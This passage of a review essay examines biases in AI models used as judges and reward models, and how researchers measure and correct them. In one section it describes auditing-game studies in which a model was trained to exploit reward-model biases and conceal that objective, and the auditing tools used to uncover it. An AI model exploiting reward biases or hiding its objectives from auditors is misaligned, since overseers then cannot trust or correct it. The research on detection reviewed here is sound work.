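| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 65% |

GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in unrelated models' code. At least part of that ratio has a more ordinary explanation than favouritism. GPT-5 is a very accurate judge, so its rate of overlooking unrelated models' failures is very small, and dividing by it gives a large ratio. The bugs left in its own code are also ones it failed to notice while writing, so it is likely to miss them again while judging, and it might well miss the same bugs in someone else's code. The ratio adjusts for a judge's general leniency but not for this tendency to miss the same bugs when writing and judging. The confidence intervals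 are probably too narrow, because they treat the tests as independent when one bug can make a program fail many of them.

This objection applies less to the IFEval results, since spotting a comma takes little insight. The ratios there were mostly close to 1, and only a few were clearly above it. Yes-or-no criteria also produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparison, though about as much as asking for a score, so they help someone who would otherwise compare answers directly. It is unclear whether they also reduce legitimate self-preference, because the ratio ignores criteria that the judge's own answer met.

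Most open-ended tasks need vaguer criteria. On HealthBench, whose 48,562 criteria cover medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated its own performance by about 4 points compared with a panel of five judges. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria about accuracy. So were criteria that subtract points for faults. Pombal and colleagues suggest using disagreement between judges to flag risky criteria, and dropping those criteria reduced self-preference on IFEval. In medicine, dropping them could mean no longer assessing whether a chatbot speaks to a patient appropriately.

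### Changing the judge's internal activations

Prompts and edits leave the judge itself as it was. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), by several of the researchers who later devised the Evaluator Quality Baseline, instead changes the activations inside the model while it judges. In the simpler of its two methods, the researchers collect biased and unbiased verdicts from the judge, record the activations h for each at some layer, and average the differences:

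v = average of [h(unbiased) − h(biased)].

During judging, they replace h with h + α·v, where α sets how strongly v is applied. A second method finds v by gradient descent. On news summaries, adding α·v at layer 14 brought a self-preferring judge's votes close to the intended average, whether or not the judge knew who wrote each summary.

Steering relies on self-preference being roughly a single direction in the model's activations, separate from the judge's opinion of quality. If the two overlap, steering will also reverse votes that the judge's answer deserved. Mahbub and Feng report that this happened, with steering flipping roughly half of the judge's correct choices of its own answer. Their account is second-hand and they were promoting a different fix, but the result is what one would expect when the same adjustment applies to every verdict.

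Fein and colleagues could use padded and concise answers to build the length direction they removed from reward models. To build a direction for self-preference, a researcher must first decide which verdicts were biased. If some of those verdicts were ordinary mistakes, the direction will partly represent the judge's mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues later similarly argued that fixes should start from examples in which a control has already separated bias from judging error. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for closed models.

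### Pulling judges towards their consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, try to correct judges without any human labels. Ten models answered the same prompts, and each of them also judged all the answers in pairs. Every judge's verdicts produce a separate set of Elo ratings, which change after each comparison according to

new rating = old rating + K·(s − p),

where p is the predicted chance of winning, s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is normally fixed at 32. In UDA, a small neural network sets K and s for each comparison. It takes into account how similar each answer is to the one that the judge itself wrote. If two models have equal ratings, a win normally adds 16 points. If the network suspects favouritism and sets K to 16 and s to 0.7, the win adds only 3.2.

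Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges' uncorrected ratings. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers from 21% lower to 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. The trained network was then applied to 100 new prompts that had human ratings.

| Ratings | Spread between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
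|---|---|---|
| Individual judges, uncorrected | 194 | 0.65 |
| Individual judges with UDA | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer as input | 66 | 0.51 |
| Plain average of the uncorrected judges | n/a | 0.89 |

When the network could not see the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but they agreed with people less than they had before any correction. So closer agreement between judges doesn't prove that a fix has worked. A plain average of the judges' verdicts also did better than UDA. These correlations are imprecise because there were only ten models to rate, but someone who already has ten judges' verdicts has little reason to do anything more complicated than average them. UDA may be more useful afterwards, for correcting one judge at a time.

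The consensus is also unhelpful when one judge is right and the others are wrong. If the best model correctly rates its own answers higher than weaker judges do, UDA lowers that rating too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that well-calibrated judges may lose some accuracy.

They justify the method with a simplified model in which each judge's error ε moves part of the way towards the average error:

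new ε = α·ε + (1 − α)·(average ε).

The total size of the errors can't increase. If one judge overrates a model by 100 points and another underrates it by 100, setting α to 0.5 halves both errors. But if one overrates it by 100 points and the other by 50, the errors become 87.5 and 62.5, which still total 150. Zhang and colleagues warn that a preference most judges share, such as one for verbosity, would survive the procedure and might grow stronger.

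### Using a different judge

That warning supports the best argument against the idea that self-preference is harder to correct than length bias. Self-preference arises only when a model judges its own answer, so anyone can avoid it by choosing another judge, without an answer key, an estimate of the bias or a theory of its cause. Changing judges, or using a panel of them, does not reduce length bias if the new judges also favor long answers. On this view, self-preference is the easier of the two to correct, and the fixes above are mostly unnecessary.

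Many evaluations can avoid self-preference by using a judge from a company whose models aren't being compared. A hospital comparing three companies' models, for example, can use a fourth company's model as the judge. Mahbub and Feng recommend not letting a model judge its own answers, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* recommends using judges from several families and reporting their results separately. The second recommendation matters in medicine, where OpenAI's models are the most common judges and the two the study tested had the largest self-preference.

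A mixed panel that includes the model under test only reduces self-preference. If one of n judges gives a candidate a bonus of a, the panel's average rises by a/n. Similarly, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. They also found that including accurate judges mattered more than including many families.

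Family preference causes the same difficulty when the judge and the candidate are different models from the same family. Results from Awuni and colleagues imply that a judge gives its own family about 5 points more support than a neutral judge would. Averaged across a four-judge panel with one judge from the candidate's family, that bonus is 1.25 points, slightly more than the median gap between neighbours in the AlpacaEval top ten. If both candidates have a judge from their family on the panel, the two bonuses roughly cancel, but a candidate whose family has no judge there is at a disadvantage. Awuni and colleagues found that adding up the votes of a panel with one judge from a candidate's family gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those changes must come from ordinary disagreement between judges, since removing one family from the balanced panel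 also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of results.

Excluding judges related to the models being compared solves self-preference, as long as the evaluator knows which models are related. Developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, which can lead to preference leakage, where a judge favors models trained on its outputs. Pombal and colleagues say that how to define and measure relatedness is still an open question.

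An impartial panel can still be wrong. The balanced panel in Awuni and colleagues' study agreed with the human consensus on 57.1% of pairs, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common human verdict. Adding more judges helps less than expected because they make many of the same errors. Because of these shared errors, replacing a strong judge with a panel of weaker ones may lower accuracy by more than self-preference did, even though the errors don't bring that bias back.

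Money is a smaller obstacle. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers, and estimate that human annotators would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500. That is about 4 cents an answer for two strong outside judges, which almost anyone running a leaderboard can afford. At the same rate, scoring a million answers during a training run would cost about $39,000, which is affordable for a large developer but not for most university groups. The developer of the strongest model has a different problem, because every outside judge is weaker than that model.

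Some training methods also have a model judge its own answers by design, so using an outside judge would mean changing the method. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which the model gets better at satisfying its own preferences rather than at the task. A fixed bonus for its own work would do no harm here, because the model wrote all the answers it compares and each would get the same bonus. The danger is that the model prefers its most typical answers, such as the most predictable ones, and training then makes its next answers more typical still. The studies of fixes discussed here mostly measured verdicts, so they provide little evidence about what happens to a model trained on corrected ones.

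The other half of the argument, that nearly all judges share length bias, is weaker than it was in 2023. Several recent judges show almost no length bias on some benchmarks, and a few prefer shorter answers. So an evaluator can sometimes avoid length bias by changing judges too, and can find a suitable judge by counting words.

Where a competent, unrelated judge is available, as is the case for most public leaderboards, self-preference is easier to avoid than length bias is to correct. Using another judge doesn't make the original one any fairer, though, and it doesn't help someone who has to rely on a model's judgment of its own work.

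### What is hard in principle and what needs more work

No fix for the judge itself is reliable yet, partly because researchers are trying to correct different things. Reasoning looks successful by the measure Chen, Wei and colleagues use, but doubtful by the one Roytburg and colleagues use. The cause of self-preference is also unsettled, and a fix that works for an unknown reason may stop working when the models change.

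Corrections also transfer poorly. In Roytburg and colleagues' data on mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B's excess vote for its own wrong answers was +15.7 points when the rival was Mistral Small and −31.7 points when it was Phi-3.5 Mini. Subtracting its average excess of −3.8 points would leave large errors in both comparisons. Part of the variation is noise from small samples, but that noise also makes a correction hard to estimate. Zhang and colleagues showed that their correction carried over to new prompts, but they used the same ten judges for both sets of prompts.

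Neither length corrections nor self-preference corrections transfer from one model to another. Refitting a length correction takes only the new model's verdicts and word counts, which a leaderboard already has, but refitting a self-preference correction requires new outside opinions about quality.

Self-preference is hard to correct in principle because doing so requires an outside opinion. One judge's verdicts alone can't show how much of its preference for its own answers comes from bias and how much from their quality, so they can't confirm that a fix worked. If a judge picks its own answers less often after a fix, it may have become fairer, or it may have started to reject its own answers even when they are better. An answer key would settle the matter, but Pombal and colleagues point out that people use LLM judges mainly where none exists. And where reasonable people disagree about which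 answer is better, there may be no fact about how much of a judge's preference counts as bias.

The other gaps remain because the research hasn't been done. None of these studies compares all the fixes on the same judges and questions, and most tested models from 2024 and 2025. Researchers could build steering vectors from examples that have passed a control for judging error, and they could reword both answers instead of only the judge's own. Above all, they could report how each fix affects the answers a judge got right, as Mahbub and Feng did with one extra table.

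Researchers have done more work on correcting length bias than self-preference, but the review by Lamparth and colleagues found the evidence for corrections to reward models lacking for length bias too.

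## Evaluator priorities that are harder to see than self-preference

Length bias was tractable because length is visible and researchers could vary it. They also had a workable standard of quality and some nearly unbiased judges to compare a suspect judge with.

Self-preference reliably meets only two of these conditions. A benchmark's records show which model wrote each answer, and an unrelated judge is often available. But no edit can change only an answer's authorship, and open-ended tasks rarely have an agreed standard of quality.

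Judges also have other evaluator priorities, meaning the weight they consistently give to a quality or value when deciding what is better. Some of these priorities lack even the visible label and neutral judge that are available for self-preference.

### Judges and the models they taught

Preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on its own or a related model's outputs, is harder to see than self-preference. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways the model that generated the training data can be related to the judge. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, either by further training or by learning from its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

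In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B served as teachers, each answering the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. They started from versions without instruction training, so that no earlier teacher had shaped the students. The teachers then acted as judges, comparing pairs of students with different teachers on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

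Let W(i,j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. The student's average over the two judges is A(i) = [W(i,i) + W(i,j)] / 2, and its excess under its own teacher is

[W(i,i) − A(i)] / A(i).

The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, so its excess is 10/50, or 20%. Gemini's student wins 60% when Gemini judges and 40% when GPT-4o judges, so its excess is also 20%, and the score is 20%.

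| Teachers, also acting as judges | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

With only two judges, the score cannot show which one is biased. All the large scores involve Gemini, and the table would look much the same if Gemini alone favoured its students. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge is biased or that both have the same preferences.

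The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher, the model that generated the training data. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing, the score was 23.6% when teacher and judge were the same model, 8.9% when the judges were close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 2.8% when they were older relatives (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). However, the effect hardly weakened when the researchers trained new students on the first students' answers, with scores still between 19.3% and 22.3%. A developer who trains a model on a small open model's outputs could therefore give it the preferences of a teacher the developer has never used.

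Li and colleagues argue that preference leakage is harder to detect than earlier biases, partly because developers rarely disclose their training data. Mixing the teacher's answers with other data lowered the leakage score roughly in proportion, and no threshold separated contaminated students from clean ones. The judges were also poor at recognizing their students' answers, with accuracies between 30% and 53%, when guessing would give about 50%. Yet a small text classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers a student was trained on 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance.

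The lack of disclosure is the strongest of these reasons. A judge's failure to recognize its students doesn't stop an outsider from measuring the bias, and the classifier's success shows that the students' text carries clear traces of the teacher. But the researchers could train that classifier only because they knew which model had taught each student. An outsider studying a commercial model with several undisclosed teachers has no such labels and may not know which judges to exclude.

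Having another model rewrite the answers to neutralize their style removed some of those traces and reduced the bias. The score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also be alike without either having learned from the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity from the models' answers alone, so they don't need to know how anyone trained them. Their measure is

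κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question if each chose according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and each question has n options, it equals

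a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b) / (n − 1).

Suppose both models give the correct option a probability of 0.7 on average, and there are four options. Expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. If they actually agree 64% of the time, κ is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. Without the adjustment, any two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right.

Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since capable models resemble capable judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice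 version of the exam (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues call a judge's tendency to favour models similar to itself "affinity bias", by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Mistakes that the judge shares with a model could produce this bias even without the liking that the name suggests. The cause matters little in practice to someone choosing a judge, since a judge from another company can still favour one of the models being compared.

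Similarity is easier to detect than preference leakage because anyone with both models' answers can calculate it. Finding a neutral judge is harder. In the study, which covered models from 2024 and earlier, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, the judges competent enough to assess a leading model are also the most likely to share its errors.

Reward models can also favour the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable an answer was to one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, but each of the five reward models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude for some language models. The calculation requires token probabilities, so the researchers could not run it for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

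### Values inherited from a base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on human choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked whether the original model's values survive that training. They tested ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

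The researchers turned thousands of scores into a measure of values using a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion words concern relationships (love, family, friendship). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't just scoring familiar words higher. The differences were medium-sized (about 0.4 standard deviations).

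The same lean appeared in the original language models before any reward training. To compare them directly, the researchers scored each word by

½(p + q)·(log q − log p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. If Gemma gave "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gave it 0.2, the score would be −0.44. The factor ½(p + q) prevents words that neither model would ever say from dominating the list. On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model.

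Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. Because only the starting model differed, the remaining gap is good evidence of inheritance. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 choices or more. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 choices. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 choices, perhaps because the training method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities.

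Even if the gap between two reward models closed, that would not prove that the inherited values had gone, because the models could have converged by learning the values of the people who made the choices. Comparing Llama, Gemma and Qwen would also miss any value that all three inherited from similar training text, just as comparing judges misses tastes they all share. Every reward model has some starting point, so none can serve as a neutral judge.

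One-word replies are also an artificial test. They show that the lean exists, but not how often it changes a verdict on a full answer about, say, whether to move away from one's parents for work. Accuracy, tone and length would also affect that verdict, and an evaluator who wasn't looking for the lean would probably miss it.

### Finding a priority that someone has hidden

Researchers can test their detection methods by planting a priority in a model and asking others to find it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model it had trained to serve the biases of reward models. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the model first learned about 52 such biases from invented documents, including a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit the biases and hide that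 it did so. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective in an auditing game. AI investigators were less reliable. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activations succeeded in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. The tools for inspecting activations and searching training data were key to winning, and people outside a company usually have neither. These results may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

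The 2025 replication, built on Llama 3.3 70B, shows that conversation alone can reveal little. After training to conceal its objective, the model almost never disclosed it, even when the automated questioner already knew what it was. But the researchers found an internal feature that became active whenever the model exploited one of the biases. They weren't sure that an investigator who didn't already know the objective would have understood the feature.

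*Diff Mining* (2026) examined the audited model another way, by looking for words whose scores fine-tuning had changed. These included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one of the biases) and "AI", which pointed to the theme connecting the biases.

*AuditBench* tests more kinds of hidden behaviour, with 56 models that each have one of 14. Some resemble evaluator priorities, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete. But results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for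 the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some tools also made the investigator worse. One steered the model's activations towards honesty, and the model then reported faults it didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

These experiments show that hidden priorities can be found, but someone had planted a single priority and could confirm when an investigator had found it. When a priority arises by accident, auditors have no such record to check against, so an audit that finds nothing may have missed it. The narrow training used to plant a priority may also leave clearer traces inside a model than values it absorbed gradually from huge amounts of text.

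### Searching for biases nobody has named

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases that no one has planted. A teacher model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to appeal to a known bias. The judge under test then compares the answers and explains its choices. Whenever the judge chooses the wrong answer, it has to defend that choice at greater length, and the teacher checks the defence for signs of other biases. To test a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a second set of pairs to appeal to that bias. If the judge then makes more errors than before, *BiasScope* adds the bias to its list and uses it to find others.

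This produced between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small judges, including a preference for novel information and one for answers that match the source text word for word. On average, exploiting the biases raised the judges' error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points.

The number of biases is less reliable than the method. The researchers accepted a candidate bias if it increased errors at all, and a rewrite with no real effect would do that by chance about half the time. Length also accounts for much of the effect. On RewardBench, the rewritten answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate was only 27.9% after the researchers cut those answers back to their original length. The cuts may also have removed some of the features under test. Still, someone who skipped this check could mistake length bias for a collection of new biases.

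*RewardExplainer* (2026) needs less data. It used 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model to identify six features that might earn undeserved reward, such as prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

BiasScope's check works because JudgeBench has objectively correct answers. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, studied questions that have no such answers. They collected 27,734 pairs of answers that people had compared, then had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge the same pairs. A small neural network sorted the differences between paired answers into 32 features. Another model wrote a description of each feature, and 18 of the descriptions passed a check on new examples. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding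 length and the other features constant.

All three judges favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. GPT-5.1 and Claude also favoured answers that fulfilled harmful requests about six percentage points less than people did. This difference may explain some apparent self-preference. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer, the feature for handling harmful requests was active. Measuring only authorship would miss this possible cause.

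Most of what drives the verdicts still lacks a description. The 32 features predicted the judges' choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained directly on the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of its 32 features had a description that passed the check.

### When people disagree about what is better

A judge that differs from people is not necessarily wrong. Wedgwood and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on legal advice. GPT-5.1 was about 16 points more favourable than the users to answers that clarified the facts or formal procedures instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance equipment. Calling this a bias assumes that the Reddit users were right, but they bear none of the costs of a failed lawsuit, and many lawyers would probably agree with GPT-5.1. The researchers leave open which preferences a judge should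 have.

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the question and all the other features are fixed. They point out that many different reward functions fit the same set of human choices, so a spurious feature can look exactly like one that matters, however large the dataset. For length, an experimenter can often get around this problem by padding an answer whose correctness is known. For a value such as independence, the definition is hard to apply because it assumes a single true reward, and people who disagree about independence would each supply a different one.

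Suppose two answers advise someone on whether to leave a family business, one stressing independence and the other loyalty. Half of the human raters choose the independence answer 80% of the time, and the other half choose it 20% of the time. An LLM judge chooses it 80% of the time. The judge has a bias of 30 points relative to the average rater, who chooses that answer 50% of the time, but no bias relative to the first group and a bias of 60 points relative to the second. Recruiting more raters from the first group would make the same judge look fairer. Retraining the judge to choose the independence answer half the time would match the average but neither group.

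An evaluator can still detect some faults without deciding whose values are right. If the developer has stated how much weight the judge should give independence, the evaluator can check whether its verdicts follow that statement. An evaluator who suspects a hidden national loyalty can swap the country names in two policy answers and check whether the judge's preference changes. But a judge that gave loyalty to family the same heavy weight in every case would pass both checks if no stated policy contradicted it, and users would disagree about whether that weight was biased or wise.

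## Whether priorities that are hard to detect are also hard to revise

A judge that gives too much weight to family loyalty, by some users' standards, may go on doing so for as long as nobody notices. The history of length bias and self-preference suggests an argument that priorities of this kind will last:

1. Researchers corrected length bias soon after naming it, because length is easy to measure.
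2. They named self-preference at the same time and still dispute how large it is, because it is hard to measure.
3. Subtler priorities, such as the weight a judge gives to independence or loyalty, are harder to measure than self-preference.
4. People do not revise what they do not measure.
5. So these priorities may persist while LLM judges spread.

"Persist" could mean either path dependence or lock-in here. Under path dependence, past choices still affect the present, but people can undo the effect with effort. Lock-in is a state that nobody can change any longer in practice.

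### Degrees of path dependence

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, using the contest between two video recorder formats, VHS and Beta. Buyers wanted the same format as other people, so early sales influenced later ones. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was first-degree path dependence, in which history decided the outcome and nobody lost by it. If Beta later proved better in ways that early buyers could not have known, the result was second-degree, regrettable but not a mistake at the time. Third-degree path dependence requires an error that people could have avoided or could still profitably undo. Most buyers might have preferred Beta, for instance, without knowing that others did too. (Liebowitz and Margolis reject the claim that VHS was inferior.)

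An undetected priority in a judge could be of any degree. It might do no harm, or it might do harm that no available test would have revealed. It would be third-degree if nobody ran an easy test that would have revealed the harm.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that switching costs are real costs, so keeping an inferior technology is not a mistake if replacing it would cost more than it gained. This reasoning applies less well to LLM judges, because the developer pays for the switch while users bear much of the harm. Still, it is a good reason not to treat everything that lasts as a failure. They consider even the QWERTY keyboard, the best-known example of lock-in, a highly problematic example.

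The economist Paul David listed three conditions for path dependence: the parts of a system have to fit together, a common technique becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and the investment is hard to reverse. *Path Dependence* illustrates these with railway gauges. A new railway adopts its neighbours' gauge even when its engineers would prefer another. LLM judges meet the first two conditions to some extent, since scores from different judges are hard to compare and a widely used judge makes results comparable. But a judge is easier to replace than railway track. On a leaderboard, this only requires changing the model name and paying to rerun the comparisons. It is harder to reverse the investment in a model that someone has already trained on the judge's verdicts.

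### Testing the argument

Length bias supports the argument less well than it seems to. Dubois and colleagues published a correction a year after Zheng and colleagues named the bias, but it applied to a leaderboard, and the bias persisted elsewhere. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and LLM evaluators and found that they preferred verbose responses 60.1% of the time.

Length bias also still affects training. In a second paper, *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions. They kept the scoring criteria the same and varied the judge among five options. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached a cap of 4,000 characters, compared with about 4% before training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815,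 and the score on a medical benchmark rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. The bias was easy to see and, by these two measures, easy to reduce, but someone still had to add the penalty.

Progress on self-preference may have been slower partly because researchers have put less effort into it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues observed in 2025 that researchers had given little attention to reducing it. Effort and difficulty are hard to separate because researchers tend to choose problems they can make progress on. But even with more effort, they would still have needed an outside opinion about quality.

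Position bias also supports the argument, since it had a simple remedy from the start. But three biases are a very small sample, and Zheng and colleagues chose ones they already had some reason to suspect. A list of known biases omits both the hidden ones that have lasted and any that disappeared before anyone noticed, so nobody can use it to work out how long an undetected priority usually survives.

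Subtler priorities are generally harder to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that judges implicitly give different weights to different quality criteria, so an auditor has no written record of the weights to check. But some priorities, such as national loyalty, are easy to test for once someone suspects them.

People often revise judges for other reasons, so the claim that they do not revise what they do not measure is the weakest step in the argument. Leaderboard operators replace an old judge with a cheaper or more capable one. Developers rewrite a judge's instructions after complaints about tone, or train a reward model on new human choices, which can weaken values inherited from its base model. People cannot deliberately correct a priority they do not know about, but any of these changes can remove it by accident or introduce a new one.

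How long a priority lasts when judges are replaced depends on how often each new judge shares it. Suppose that each new judge has the same chance of sharing its predecessor's priority, and that a lost priority never returns. The priority then survives ten replacements in about 0.1% of cases if that chance is 50%, and in about 35% if it is 90%. The chance could be closer to 90% for judges that learned from similar text or from one another.

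As LLM judges become more widely used, more verdicts reflect their priorities while those priorities last, and the judges have more chances to influence later judges. Wider use does not by itself make the priorities last longer.

### When a model keeps revising its own work

The simplest feedback loop has one model writing, judging and revising the same text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied it with six models from 2023 and early 2024. In the translation task, a model translated a sentence into English, listed the errors and scored the result from 0 (perfect) to −25. It then wrote a revision and kept it only if its own score had improved. The researchers measured

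bias = average of (the model's score − the true score),

using an automatic comparison with a reference translation as the true score. As a check, a graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before the first revision and after the tenth. GPT-4's overrating of its own work rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations had become more fluent but not measurably more accurate.

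Revising a text does not alter the model's weights, so the judge stays the same even though it appears to increasingly favor its own work. Selection alone can produce much of the increase, because a model that keeps whichever version it scores highest tends to keep versions it has overrated by chance.

In a second experiment, where the effect of selection is easier to calculate, Xu and colleagues had three open models score several of their own translations. As the pool grew from one translation to 32, the bias rose by 3.7 points for DeepSeekMoE, 6.1 for Mixtral and 12.2 for Llama 2 7B. If an unbiased judge's scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and it picked the highest-scoring of 32 equally good translations, it would overrate its choice by about 10 points on average. Selection cannot explain why the models overrated their first drafts, but it makes the growth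 weak evidence that self-preference reinforces itself.

When a separate system that could see the reference translation marked the errors, the bias fell and the translations improved. A larger model also helped, since the bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after the fifth round while the bias of the two smaller versions kept rising.

Later studies confirm that self-refinement can fail in newer models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that GPT-OSS 20B became less accurate over successive revisions, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts grew steadily more accurate. The proposed cause is that errors in an earlier draft mislead the model when it rereads them, which could happen even if the model doesn't favour its own work. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models stopped revising after three or four rounds although their answers were still inadequate, and even the best model met the benchmark's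 standard on fewer than 32% of tasks after five rounds. The models may have overrated their answers or failed to see what was missing. In either case, the revision loop ends with the conversation unless someone trains a model on the results.

### When verdicts train the next model

Replacing a judge stops its influence on later training but does not change the models already trained with its rewards. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the medical benchmark, depending only on which of five judges had supplied the reward. The untrained model scored 0.257, so the gap between the best and worst judges (0.043) was slightly larger than the gain from training with the worst one (0.039).

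The loop closes when the trained model also becomes the next judge. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions, using its own verdicts as the reward and GPT-5 as the standard of quality. When they left the model's verdicts unaltered, about 85% agreed with GPT-5 at the start. Three rounds of training raised that agreement to 91.1% and improved the answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

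The researchers then reversed some correct verdicts and compared training in which the judge changed along with the model to training in which it stayed fixed. Both shared the same first round. When 72% of the initial verdicts were right, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points over the next two rounds if the judge changed, and by 0.1 if it stayed fixed. When 17% were right, quality fell by a further 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the fixed one.

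This experiment is the best evidence that a loop can amplify a judge's errors, and it also shows that keeping the judge out of the training is an easy precaution. However, the errors were random reversals, and a consistent preference might behave differently. The experiment also could not have detected a priority that Llama shares with GPT-5, because it counted agreement with GPT-5 as correct.

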